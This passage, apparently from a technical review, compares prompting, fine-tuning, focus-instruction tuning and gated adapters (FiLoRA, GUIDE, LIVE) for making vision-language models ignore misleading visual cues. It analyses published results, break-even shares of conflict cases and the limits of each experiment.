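| Training pictures | Llama, original conflict cases | Llama, ordinary cases | Qwen, original conflict cases | Qwen, ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
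| Ordinary | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original conflict | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated conflict | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated conflict and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated conflict cases more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on cues it hadn't seen. Training on ordinary pictures, the control, accounted for none of Qwen's gain and about 7 points of Llama's 38-point gain. The mixed training set kept about two thirds of Qwen's gain and halved the drop in accuracy on ordinary cases.

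The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking past a distracting feature. The models may instead have learned a cruder habit of distrusting the most obvious answer, which would explain why accuracy rose on conflict cases and fell on ordinary ones. But Qwen can't simply have rejected its first choice every time. It originally got 64.8% of the conflict cases wrong, so always switching could score at most 64.8%, and it reached 78.4%.

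### How common conflict cases must be

Whether retraining reduces the total number of errors depends on the share of conflict cases in the workload, q. For Qwen trained on generated conflict cases, the change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is

43.2q − 14.0(1 − q).

This is positive only if q is greater than 14.0/(43.2 + 14.0) = 14.0/57.2, or about 24%. The same calculation gives the other break-even points:

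| Remedy | Change on original conflict cases | Change on ordinary cases | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, generated conflict training | +43.2 | −14.0 | 24% |
| Qwen, mixed training | +29.6 | −6.7 | 19% |
| Llama, generated conflict training | +38.4 | −16.6 | 30% |
| Llama, mixed training | +29.6 | −8.7 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, warning | +25.8 | −1.9 | 7% |
| Llama, warning | +14.5 | −0.3 | 2% |
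| Qwen, warning | +13.7 | +1.9 | None |

Retraining also has to outperform the warning, which is a stricter test. For Qwen, the warning, training on conflict cases alone and training on the mixed set all improve overall accuracy by about 6 points when 35% of cases are conflict cases. Below that share the warning does best, and above it training on conflict cases alone does best. On these figures the mixed set is never clearly best, but it is a reasonable compromise when the share is unknown.

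Conflict cases this difficult are probably much rarer than 35% in most workloads. GPT-4o got 20% of the source questions wrong, so even if misleading cues had caused every error, the share of conflict cases would be below Qwen's 24% threshold. The 1,717 candidates left after GPT-4o's screening are 3% of the questions. At that share, training Qwen on conflict cases alone would lower overall accuracy by about 12 points, and mixed training by almost 6.

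These calculations count every error equally. If an error on a conflict case does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold for Qwen becomes 14.0/(14.0 + 43.2k). With k = 10, it falls to about 3%.

The loss on ordinary cases may also be partly avoidable. The adapters were trained on fewer than 900 generated pictures, ten times over, which is fairly aggressive. PURGE, the unlearning method described earlier, used about 16,000 examples. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that, on 4,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, PURGE corrected 940 of LLaVA's answers and made only 12 correct ones wrong. But PURGE trains on that kind of question, and SpuriVerse's ordinary cases are more varied.

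### Problems with the comparison

Each test split contained only about 25 original conflict cases, so Qwen's gain of 43.2 points amounts to about 11 questions. The result varied by 3.2 points between splits for Qwen and 9.1 for Llama. On the roughly 250 generated test pictures, Qwen's gain was smaller, at 33.7 points, which raises its break-even share from 24% to 29%.

A bigger concern is that the unmodified models' scores differ between experiments. Qwen scored 70.2% on ordinary cases in the prompt experiment, 79.8% in the main evaluation and 81.2% on the test splits for fine-tuning. Different splits can explain the small gap between the last two figures, but probably not the 9.6 points between the first two. If the main evaluation is the right baseline, the warning lowered Qwen's score on ordinary cases by 7.6 points, and the warning's break-even share is about 30%. The step-by-step prompt's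 score was also below 79.8%, so something in the prompt experiment's set-up may have lowered all three of its scores. The claim that the warning did not lower Qwen's score on ordinary cases depends on this explanation.

The researchers selected the questions from GPT-4o's errors, so almost anything that changes its answers will turn some of them from wrong to right. Even when asked again with the letter-only prompt, it answered about 16% correctly instead of zero. Its 25.8-point gain from the warning therefore probably overstates the gain on new questions.

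The two methods also gave the models very different amounts of information. The fine-tuned models learned from hundreds of labelled conflict cases, while the warning included no examples and didn't name the cue. SpuriVerse therefore doesn't show how well an instruction about a known cue could work.

The order of the answer options may have inflated the gains from fine-tuning. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found that option B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A model that always chose B would beat every unmodified model on the original cases, and fine-tuning could teach a preference for B without changing how the model uses pictures. If B is correct less often in the ordinary cases, this preference would also lower accuracy on them.

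Ye and colleagues' results show that this can happen. When they fine-tuned Llama on 641 questions from other collections, its accuracy on SpuriVerse rose from 39.6% to 50.2% with the options in their original order, but only from 39.8% to 40.2% with the options shuffled. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the order. A preference for B probably can't explain all of Qwen's rise to 78.4% in the original experiment, but it could explain much of it. Repeating that experiment with shuffled options would show how much.

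Ye and colleagues found that a prompt worked better than retraining for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when they shuffled the answer options and used their own training data. The unmodified model scored 37.5%, and asking it to reason step by step raised this to 47.4%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, lowered it to 34.8%. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating correct answers, the model scored 44.5%. The 641 training questions required several steps of reasoning but weren't conflict cases, so general practice in reasoning doesn't seem to replace training on misleading pictures.

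The best result, 53.8%, came from splitting the work between two models. A language model without access to the image sends simple questions to an unmodified Qwen, such as whether a mug is red, and uses the replies to work out the answer. Reinforcement learning trains only the language model. Accuracy on everyday questions was 76.4%, slightly below the 77.6% for step-by-step prompting.

### False assumptions in the question

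A cleaner comparison comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, who tested a prompt and two kinds of retraining on the same 2,000 questions with the same baseline. The misleading cue was a false assumption in the question, such as asking for the colour of a ball when the picture has no ball. The prompt told the model to check whether the picture contained what the question mentioned. These are the shares of answers that accepted something false:

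| Model | Unmodified | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.6% | 62.1% | 26.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4% | 40.1% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.7% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 33.8% |

Retraining did better than the prompt for all three models, and the prompt made the smallest model worse. For GPT-4o, which the researchers didn't retrain, the prompt made almost no difference. The model that graded these answers had also supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, which could favour that method, but another grader ranked the methods in the same order.

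Every training and test question contained a false assumption, so a model could do well by learning to object to everything. Somewhat reassuringly, Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on most broader tests barely changed after retraining, but an older model, InstructBLIP, lost about half its score on one test.

### Worked examples and reinforcement learning

A prompt can also include worked examples. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried both examples and reinforcement learning on models that may answer from a question's wording and general knowledge instead of the picture. They wrote four new questions for each of 540 pictures. For three of the four question types, they tested prompts containing related questions with correct answers. The most helpful kind of example raised average accuracy across eleven models by 8.0, 18.0 and 18.5 points on those three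 types.

Those gains overstate how much examples would help in normal use, because the examples were about the same picture as the question. If someone asks which of two bars in a chart is taller, telling the model the height of each bar gives away most of the answer, and a user who already knew the heights would have less need to ask.

Singla and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning, using a separate adapter for each type of question. Accuracy on 100 held-out pictures rose by 17 to 27 points. Some of that gain may reflect better formatting, since the reward also depended on the answer's format. The more useful test had 200 questions from sources outside the training data. The unmodified model scored 40.9%, the best adapter 58.4% and the other three between 48.6% and 52.6%.

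It is less clear whether the model came to rely less on the wording. Without the picture, six open-weight models answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly, so the wording alone rarely gave the right answer. The new questions were also harder than the originals, and the model may instead have become better at difficult visual questions. The results don't separate conflict cases from ordinary ones, so they can't be used to calculate a break-even point.

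Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported results for conflict and ordinary cases separately in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, but they tested only examples, not retraining. They avoided the copying problem in Vo and colleagues' experiment by balancing the answers in their examples and mixing ordinary with altered pictures where possible. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on conflict cases and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on conflict cases and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones, so it would break even overall if about 10% of cases were conflict cases.

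The loss on normal cases was larger for counting, where the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on animals with an unusual number of legs but lost 7.0 on normal animals. The break-even share is therefore 18%, close to the 19% for Qwen's mixed training on SpuriVerse. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less from examples. On questions about which way an object faces, examples made the 8-billion-parameter model worse on conflict cases.

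### A test on current open models

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared prompts, examples and a trained remedy on newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. They combined pictures of two different objects into one image and asked the model to choose the option that best described it. Neither object was the right answer. They measured how often each remedy made the model choose the object they wanted.

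Prompts worked almost perfectly when the objects were side by side or one above the other, and they also worked when an object conflicted with a word written over it. Qwen3.5-9B chose the word 12.0% of the time by default and 98.5% when told to. But when one picture partly covered another, it followed instructions to choose the front picture only 68.4% of the time and the back picture 63.2%. Several of the cues for which prompting worked poorly were also hard for simple classifiers to extract from the image network's output. This supports the earlier explanation that an instruction can't make a model use evidence that barely reaches its language model.

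Adding five examples to the prompt almost never helped. Gemma-4-12B chose the upper picture 69.1% of the time by default, but only 8.4% of the time when given examples meant to direct it there. Wang and colleagues may have gotten better results because they used larger models and more examples. Their questions also stated what to look for, whereas Gavrikov and colleagues' models apparently had to infer from the examples which object to choose.

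The training method adds a few learned vectors, called steering tokens, to the image patches while the model's own weights stay frozen. In tests of front versus back and fine versus coarse detail, models with the tokens chose the intended object 87% to 99% of the time. The same models did so at most 68% of the time with prompts. As with a gated adapter, an engineer could add the tokens for one question and leave them out for the next. Because these images have no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the tokens would reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

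## Training a model to obey instructions about features

Telling an unmodified model to ignore a cue has had mixed results, possibly because ordinary training includes few examples in which the right output depends on an instruction about which evidence to use. Developers can add such examples so that the model learns during training what "ignore the background" means.

### Focus labels

The simplest version is Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), which Lamb and colleagues developed for text-only models. Each training example has a question, a true answer, and a *focus instruction* that names a feature to use, a feature to ignore, or both. The target answer, called the *focus label*, depends on this instruction.

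In a typical example, a man and a woman are both present at a job interview for an engineer, and the passage shows that the woman asked the technical question. What the passage says is the core feature. The misleading cue is the stereotype that links engineering with men. If the question is who asked the technical question, these are the focus labels:

| Focus instruction | Focus label |
|---|---|
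| None | The woman |
| Focus on the passage | The woman |
| Ignore gender | The woman |
| Focus on gender | The man |
| Focus on gender and ignore the passage | The man |

In general, let y be the true answer and y_s the answer that the cue suggests. The focus label is y_s if the instruction is to focus on the cue, and y in every other case. Training minimises the average of

−ln p(focus label | task instruction, focus instruction, input).

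The loss is the ordinary one, but the target depends on the instruction. For each example, the training program picks a focus instruction at random. It leaves the instruction out 5% of the time, so the model also learns to answer without one.

The label for "focus on gender" is deliberately the wrong answer that a model would give if it relied on the cue, so following the instruction changes the model's answer. Training on this label doesn't teach the model to answer other questions for which the cue is real evidence, such as where someone photographed a bird. It also teaches the model to give stereotyped answers on request, which a developer may not want in a public product.

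### Why the cue should not predict the answer

Suppose a developer applied this method to the 1,000 bird pictures described earlier, where the background matches the bird in 950. Half of the instructions say to use the bird, and half say to use the background. For the 950 matching pictures, both instructions have the same target. A model that ignored the instructions and always used the background would match the target in 97.5% of cases, so training would do little to teach the model what the instructions mean.

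If the background matched the bird in only half of the pictures, the same model would match the target in 75% of cases. No model that ignores the instructions could do better, so the model would have to learn to follow them to eliminate the remaining errors.

Lamb and colleagues therefore built their synthetic training sets so that each cue appears with its associated answer in one case out of N, where N is the number of possible answers. The cue then carries no information about the true answer. In one set, a language model inserted the word "Bayesian" or "Pineapple" into short texts without changing their sentiment. "Bayesian" stood for a positive label and "Pineapple" for a negative one, but in training each word appeared equally often with both labels.

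This balance isn't strictly necessary. The researchers didn't rebalance BBQ, a collection of questions about social stereotypes, and the method still worked there.

### Results in text

BBQ covers nine kinds of social bias. Lamb and colleagues trained on six and kept three for testing. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's answers that matched the focus label. In each cell, the first number is for the six biases in the training set and the second is for the other three.

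| Method | "Ignore" the bias | "Focus on" the bias |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.0% / 82.9% | 33.8% / 32.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 77.7% / 81.4% | 40.8% / 38.1% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 100.0% / 98.1% | 24.8% / 24.9% |
| Fine-tuning on focus labels, without the instructions | 84.7% / 86.3% | 39.6% / 33.5% |
| FIT | 99.9% / 97.6% | 94.1% / 85.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on true answers did as well as FIT when the instruction was to ignore the bias, so on this test FIT has no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for a user who always wants the model to ignore stereotypes. The researchers also compared FIT with Product of Experts, a debiasing method that trains a second model on the biased answers and uses its predictions while training the main one. The two methods were about equally accurate on the true answers, but the model trained with Product of Experts kept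 giving the true answer when told to focus on the bias.

FIT's advantage is that the instruction changes what the model does. The best evidence is the model's score of 85.2% on biases it hadn't been trained on, compared with 32.0% without training. Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B scored 83.2% and 83.5% on the same test. The result for ignoring a new bias is less informative, because a model can get it right by answering the question correctly without using the instruction.

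The three held-out biases also closely resemble the other six, since each links a social group with a stereotype. The researchers tried a harder case with sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The cues were superficial similarities, such as the second sentence using only words from the first. After training on two of these cues, Llama followed instructions about the third much less accurately. The three cues overlap, and one pair can contain all of them. Pictures have similar overlaps, for instance between an object's colour and its material.

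Another experiment shows that focusing on a cue requires more knowledge than ignoring it. The task was again to judge sentence pairs, and the cue was the type of text they came from. During training, each type stood for one answer (fiction, for example, stood for "neutral"). On new types of text, the models still gave the true answer more than 80% of the time when told to ignore the type. They did poorly when told to focus on it, because they couldn't know which answer a new type stood for.

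FIT can also reduce ordinary accuracy. When told to ignore the type of text, Vicuna was right in 78.1% of cases after FIT and 89.1% after fine-tuning on true answers. The gap was 1.4 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. Vicuna may have needed more training than the other models to learn two ways of answering.

FIT did little measurable damage to general ability, but one of the checks was weak. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.8 points after FIT. But Llama and Mistral had scored only about 30% before training, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so their scores had little room to fall. Ratings of how well the models followed 500 general instructions also barely changed, which is more reassuring. Replacing the focus instructions with paraphrases made almost no difference.

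### FiLoRA uses one adapter for each kind of evidence

FiLoRA extends this idea to images, audio and video. FIT trains one adapter for all instructions, whereas Chung and colleagues train several and use the instruction to set how strongly each one acts.

The developer first divides the evidence into kinds, such as meaning, visual appearance, background and sound. Each kind gets its own low-rank adapter, with r = 8. A small text network reads the directive and produces one gate between 0 and 1 for each adapter. For "Focus on the plot and ignore the poster's style", it might produce 0.8 for meaning and 0.2 for appearance. Each adapted weight matrix then becomes

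W′ = W + Σ g_k ΔW_k,

where ΔW_k is the adapter for evidence of kind k and g_k is its gate. The same gates apply in every layer and throughout the answer. They depend only on the directive, so a given directive produces the same gates for every picture.

The training target also depends on the directive. It is the true label when the directive emphasises core evidence, and a *proxy label* when the directive emphasises a cue. A proxy label is an estimate of what a model would answer from the cue alone. For films, it is the genre that a frozen vision-language model predicts from the poster's colours, lettering and layout. Proxy labels serve the same purpose as FIT's cue-based answers, but they are a model's predictions and may reflect evidence it was supposed to leave out.

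An optional penalty pushes the gates in the intended direction. For each example, the loss is

−ln p(target) + λ Σ α_k g_k.

Here α_k is +1 for an adapter that the directive should suppress, −1 for one it should strengthen and 0 for the rest. With α_k = +1, a larger gate increases the loss, so training lowers the gate. λ sets the weight of this term relative to predicting the target correctly.

Chung and colleagues tested the method on film genres, using posters and plot summaries, and on two collections of recordings of actors expressing emotions. They generated about 1,000 directives for each dataset. A training run took two to three hours on one H100 processor, and the whole project used about 120 processor-hours. Once the proxy labels exist, a developer with access to the weights needs little compute to train a model this way.

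### What the gates did

*Gate modulation range* is how much a gate's value differs, on average, between directives to focus on a kind of evidence and directives to ignore it. On the film data, it was 0.42 for core evidence and 0.47 for cues. The gates clearly respond to directives, as the penalty trains them to. This shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the directives change which evidence the model's answers depend on.

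The second measure is *reliance sensitivity*:

average of |∂ ln p(y | x, directive) / ∂g_k|.

It is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer y changes with gate k, with the input x held fixed.

| | Directive to focus on core evidence | Neutral directive | Directive to ignore core evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to core gates | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| Sensitivity to cue gates | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
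| Ratio of core to cue | 2.59 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The ratio changes a lot in the intended direction, but how much depends on the wording. With the standard templates, the sensitivities were 0.18 for core gates and 0.07 for cue gates, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio fell to about 2.1 with paraphrased directives and to about 1.8 with directives that combined several requests. A user's own wording would probably have a weaker effect than the templates.

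The way the developer groups the adapters also matters. The ratio was 2.47 with one adapter for each kind of evidence, 1.53 with groups based on the model's components, and 1.08 with random groups. Random groups should give a ratio near 1, since calling one of them "core" means nothing. The drop from 2.47 to 1.53 is therefore better evidence that matching the adapters to kinds of evidence helps.

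The researchers also used FiLoRA to write captions for photographs. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Across seven kinds of directive, scores ranged from 109.7 (focusing on appearance) to 113.5 (suppressing the background). Directives therefore had little effect on caption quality, but the comparison doesn't include the original model, so we can't tell from these scores whether training raised or lowered quality.

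The example captions follow the directives, but sometimes lose useful information. For a photograph of a bird by the sea, the model described a tall grey bird with an orange beak when directed to focus on appearance, and wrote "An animal is standing near the water outdoors" when directed to avoid it. The second caption leaves out that the animal is a bird as well as its colours, presumably because people recognise birds by how they look. For someone who wanted to know the species, that directive would have removed the core feature.

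In the experiment most relevant to misleading cues, Chung and colleagues removed the cues from the input and compared each model's answers before and after. FiLoRA's answers changed less often than those of a fully fine-tuned model, a model with one ordinary adapter and a model that received only a prompt. Its accuracy also fell more gradually as the researchers suppressed more of the cues.

This is good evidence that the trained model depends less on those cues than the alternatives do. But an answer can stay the same and be wrong both times, so the agreement score doesn't measure accuracy. None of the three alternatives uses a debiasing method, and a model trained on pictures with changed backgrounds might be just as stable without any directive. The experiment therefore can't show whether FiLoRA reduces errors more or less than debiasing. FIT does include a comparison with debiasing, but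 only for text.

### What remains when a gate is closed

Closing the background gate removes only what the background adapter added. The model can still use the background, because the frozen matrix W still processes the whole picture, including any cue it learned to use in pre-training.

A two-weight model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. The frozen model gives the bird a weight of 0.5 and the lake 0.6. For a woodpecker over a lake, the bird's evidence is −1 and the lake's is +1, and a positive total means "water bird". With its gate fully open, the background adapter adds 0.3 to the lake's weight. The core adapter adds 0.4 to the bird's.

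| Gates | Weight on bird | Weight on lake | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | Water bird |
| Only background open | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | Water bird |
| Only core open | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Land bird |
| Only core open, with an adapter that also subtracts 0.6 from the lake | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | Land bird |

With both gates closed, the model still misclassifies the woodpecker. Opening the core gate corrects the answer, but the lake has as much influence as before. If the woodpecker is farther away and its evidence is only −0.5, the total in the third row becomes −0.45 + 0.6 = +0.15, and the answer is wrong again. The model ignores the lake only in the last row, where the core adapter cancels the frozen weight.

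Training can produce an adapter like that, but only if doing so lowers the loss. When the directive is to use core evidence, the target is the true label, so relying on the cue still lowers the loss if the cue predicts that label. FiLoRA's proxy labels agreed with the true labels in 68% of cases for films and in 61% and 59% for the two emotion datasets. Some of this agreement may come from core evidence that influenced the proxy labels, so the cues themselves may be less predictive than these figures. Still, Chung and colleagues didn't make the cues independent of the answers, whereas FIT's synthetic datasets do. Their training therefore puts less pressure on the model to cancel its existing reliance on the cues.

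The same example shows that sensitivity to a gate differs from sensitivity to the cue. Opening the background gate changes the total at a rate of 0.3, the size of the adapter's contribution, and would do so whether the frozen weight on the lake were 0 or 6. In the last row, most of the core gate's effect on the woodpecker comes from cancelling the lake's contribution, so sensitivity to a "core" gate can partly reflect how the model handles a cue.

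The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a gate and halving its adapter would leave the model's answers exactly the same but halve the sensitivity to that gate. The paired-edit test described earlier avoids these problems because it changes the cue itself and measures the answer.

Another limit is that the kinds of evidence are fixed in training. A user can type "ignore the watermark", but if no adapter handles watermarks, the directive can only change the gates of existing adapters. Closing the gate for appearance might also suppress useful evidence about colour. Adding a new kind of evidence requires another adapter, another gate and more training. FIT has no such fixed list, which may help explain why it could handle some new biases.

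### Gates that change during the answer

The same research group addressed some of these problems in a related system, *GUIDE* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2026). *GUIDE* also uses one adapter for each kind of evidence, but its gates depend on both the directive and the model's current internal state. The system recalculates the gates for each new token, so an adapter's strength can change during a caption. The gates can also differ between two pictures with the same directive.

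The more useful change is in how they measure reliance. They disturb one kind of evidence in the input, for example by replacing the background, and calculate

average of |ln p(y | original input, directive) − ln p(y | disturbed input, directive)|.

Suppose replacing the background lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.60 under a neutral directive, but only to 0.73 under a directive to ignore the background. The measure is 0.29 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, a difference of 0.20. These probabilities are invented, but Han and colleagues found a difference of similar size on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Switching from a directive about meaning to one about appearance changed the measure by 0.19 on average across the kinds of evidence, while the answer stayed the same in 93.8% of cases.

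This comes closer to testing the cue itself, but it lacks the control edit needed to measure how much of the change came from damage to the picture. The absolute value also counts changes that make the answer more likely. On GQA, an answer may stay the same because both kinds of evidence point to it. The experiment has no separate accuracy figure for conflict cases, where obeying the directive would matter most.

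It isn't clear why training makes the gates follow the directive. GUIDE uses no proxy labels. Its loss is the ordinary task loss plus

−λ Σ [g_k ln g_k + (1 − g_k) ln(1 − g_k)].

The added term is largest when a gate is at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the gate approaches 0 or 1, so it encourages the gates to be nearly open or nearly closed. It doesn't favour any particular gate for any particular directive. For a question with one true answer, the target is the same whatever the directive, so a model could ignore the directive without increasing its loss. Pre-training may already have taught the model enough about the directives to guide the gates, but the experiments don't test this.

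Across all six datasets, the answers changed most often between a neutral directive and one that named a kind of evidence, even though the gates changed least in that comparison. On GQA, the average gate change was 0.31 and the answer stayed the same in 89.7% of cases, compared with 0.61 and 93.8% between the directives for meaning and appearance. If directives affected the answers mainly through the gates, one would expect the opposite. Adding any request about evidence may change the model's behaviour through the prompt, apart from its effect on the gates.

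The comparisons between versions of GUIDE do favour the full system. This table gives the GQA results, where stability refers to predictions before and after the researchers disturbed the evidence:

| Version | Average gate change | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Gates that don't respond to the directive and current state | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| One shared adapter | 0.22 | 0.81 |
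| Prompt only | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The advantage over prompting was similar on the other five datasets. But the "prompt only" version has an average gate change above zero, so it apparently still has gates of some kind and may not be the same as an unmodified model with an instruction. As with FiLoRA, the comparison includes no debiasing method.

People who judged 50 captions gave the system an average of 3.72 out of 4 for following the directive and 3.59 for preserving the meaning of the scene. Captions written under a directive to suppress the background scored lowest on both. These ratings apply to what the captions mention, and a caption can leave out the background even if the model used it to identify the object. Han and colleagues warn that suppressing evidence could hide a bias while the answers stay much the same, and that the system doesn't guarantee the bias is removed.

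### Giving the instruction to the image network

Some reliance on cues may arise in the image network, so Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, feed the instruction into that network. Their system, LIVE, starts from SigLIP or SigLIP 2, contrastive models that ordinarily produce the same vector for a picture whatever the user asks. After training, the vector depends on both the picture and the instruction.

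A frozen text network first turns the instruction into a vector. A small added layer converts this into a form that the image network can process alongside the patches of the picture. Training adjusts the image network so that its output matches the text vector of the right answer. If z is the output for a picture and instruction, and a is the vector for an answer, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(m(t z·a + b)),

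where m is 1 for the right answer and −1 for a wrong one, t and b are learned numbers, and σ is the function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is low when right answers score high and wrong ones score low. To use the system, one compares z with a list of possible answers and picks the closest.

The training set contains about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer, all based on ImageNet. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers. After training, the system can answer questions about colour, position or text without a large language model. On GQA, the best version scored 71.2%, while the original SigLIP of the same size scored 12.0%. The instruction affects the GQA score, since replacing the specific questions with "Caption the image" lowered the score of a similar version from 67.4% to 13.1%.

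The specific question matters less on MMVP, a test of small differences between similar pictures. The reported score is 76.3%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier system. But the same change to "Caption the image" lowered the similar version's score only from 69.5% to 65.1%, so most of its performance didn't depend on a specific question.

The size of the lead on MMVP is also doubtful. The earlier contrastive models' category scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which fits a test with 15 pairs per category where a model must get both pictures right. LIVE's category scores include 76.7% and 83.3%, which are possible with 30 separate pictures but not with 15 pairs. If LIVE was scored on each picture separately, its task was easier. Assuming independent errors, LIVE's 76.3% would correspond to about 58% of pairs, which is still above 42.0%.

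Mao and colleagues also tested an instruction to ignore a misleading cue. They placed a text sticker naming a different kind of object on each ImageNet picture. The original SigLIP 2 identified 48.3% of the objects correctly. With the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?", LIVE identified 51.5%, only about 3 points more, even though it was built to follow instructions and the instruction named the cue.

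When the task was to read the added text instead, accuracy rose from 10.5% for the original model to 39.0% for LIVE. Training helped far more with using the text than with ignoring it. One reason may be that ordinary ImageNet pictures seldom contain text that contradicts the object, so the model had little practice ignoring such text. The frozen text network may be another reason. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can handle negation poorly, so the vector for "ignoring text" may still direct the image network towards text.

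The 3-point gain is hard to attribute to the instruction because it comes from comparing two different models. A better control would be LIVE with a question that doesn't mention text. Wording alone can have a much larger effect. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, LIVE scored 49.3% without a question and 68.2% with "Classify the main object", the best of several wordings the researchers tried. Neither figure measures how well LIVE would do on ordinary pictures when told to ignore text.

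LIVE can handle some kinds of question missing from its training. The researchers divided the questions into four broad groups and left one out of training at a time. Accuracy was between 82.5% and 83.4% on three of the groups and 74.1% on questions about basic properties, compared with 86.9% when training and testing covered all four. These were ordinary questions about ImageNet pictures, so they test whether the model can find a new kind of evidence when asked, but not whether it can disregard evidence that points to a wrong answer.

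## Choosing for interactive use

Chung and colleagues write that existing multimodal debiasing methods work mainly at training time, so they cannot accommodate instructions such as "ignore the background" or "do not use speaker identity". They argue that this limits those methods in interactive and safety-critical settings.

The claim holds for a model with one fixed behaviour. A bird classifier retrained on swapped backgrounds takes a picture and returns a label, so the user can't give it instructions. It already behaves roughly as if it had been told to ignore the background, but the user can't tell it to start using the background again.

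For generative models the claim is much weaker. PURGE, for example, changes some adapters in a model that still accepts text, so the user can type a directive, though the experiments don't test how well the debiased model would follow it. Chung and colleagues didn't compare FiLoRA with a debiased model, so their results don't show that such a model would still need the directive, or that the two remedies can't work together.

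Combining test-time instructions with debiasing in training could cause problems. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that language models become worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on images, and that the effect depends on whether the training examples specify an output format. A developer who wants a debiased model to follow instructions should probably include some in the debiasing data, and should at least measure how well the model follows them before and after training.

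### Three requests about one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a man in blue scrubs in a hospital corridor, with headphones around his neck. The corridor and the scrubs both suggest a stethoscope. A user asks what is around his neck and tells the model to ignore the background. Next, the user asks what kind of building this is, and the corridor is now useful evidence. The user then asks about the object again and tells the model to ignore both the background and the man's clothing.

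In a simple additive model with invented numbers, the headphones contribute −2, the corridor +3 and the scrubs +3, and a positive total means "stethoscope". In this example, an ordinary prompt halves a cue's effect, while a multimodal model trained to obey directives can remove it completely.

| Model | Object, ignoring the corridor | Kind of building | Object, ignoring corridor and scrubs |
|---|---|---|---|
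| Debiased against the corridor | −2 + 3 = 1, stethoscope | Evidence may be weaker | −2 + 3 = 1, stethoscope |
| Prompted | −2 + 1.5 + 3 = 2.5, stethoscope | Hospital | −2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 1, stethoscope |
| Trained to obey directives | −2 + 3 = 1, stethoscope | Hospital | −2, headphones |
| Debiased against the scrubs, then prompted | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, headphones | Hospital | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, headphones |

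On the first request, the debiased model and the directive-trained model both ignore the corridor completely but still give the wrong answer, because the scrubs, which the user didn't mention, are enough to mislead them. The prompted model is also wrong, and the user can't tell from the answer alone whether it still used the corridor or relied on another cue.

How well the debiased model handles the second request depends on its training. It may have lost information about the building if it learned to represent the man with nearly the same vector against any background, but it may have kept that information if training only suppressed false answers about objects. The prompted model can use the corridor as long as it doesn't keep applying the earlier instruction. A directive-trained model should also be able to use it, but FiLoRA's experiments change the evidence while keeping the task the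 same, so they don't test a switch from objects to places.

The third request adds a cue that the debiased model never learned to ignore, and the user can't fix that without more training. The prompted model relies less on both cues, but not by enough in this example. The directive-trained model succeeds only if its training covered clothing. In FiLoRA's caption examples, clothing and colour both fall under "appearance", so suppressing the scrubs could also suppress the headphones' appearance.

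FiLoRA has another problem here because its gates depend only on the text of the instruction. If the developer gives the gate network only the latest message, "now ignore his clothes too" may leave the background gate open. If the developer gives it the whole conversation, the network has to infer that the question about the building suspended the earlier instruction. Chung and colleagues list dialogue among the settings they haven't tested.

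The last row shows why it can help to use both methods. Debiasing removes one cue, so an imperfect instruction is enough to handle the other. However, the debiased model may no longer be able to use the scrubs when someone asks about the man's job.

### Cues that a directive can't reach

Users can tell a model to ignore only the cues they know about. Someone who photographs cartons is unlikely to suspect a factory watermark, and the search tools described earlier are meant for engineers with a collection of pictures rather than for someone in the middle of a conversation.

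Other cues are hard to put into words, and few users would think to tell a model to ignore them. For example, in one of the collections of acted emotions that Chung and colleagues annotated, the emotion labels were more closely associated with properties they call "visual surface" and "visual effects" than with small facial movements.

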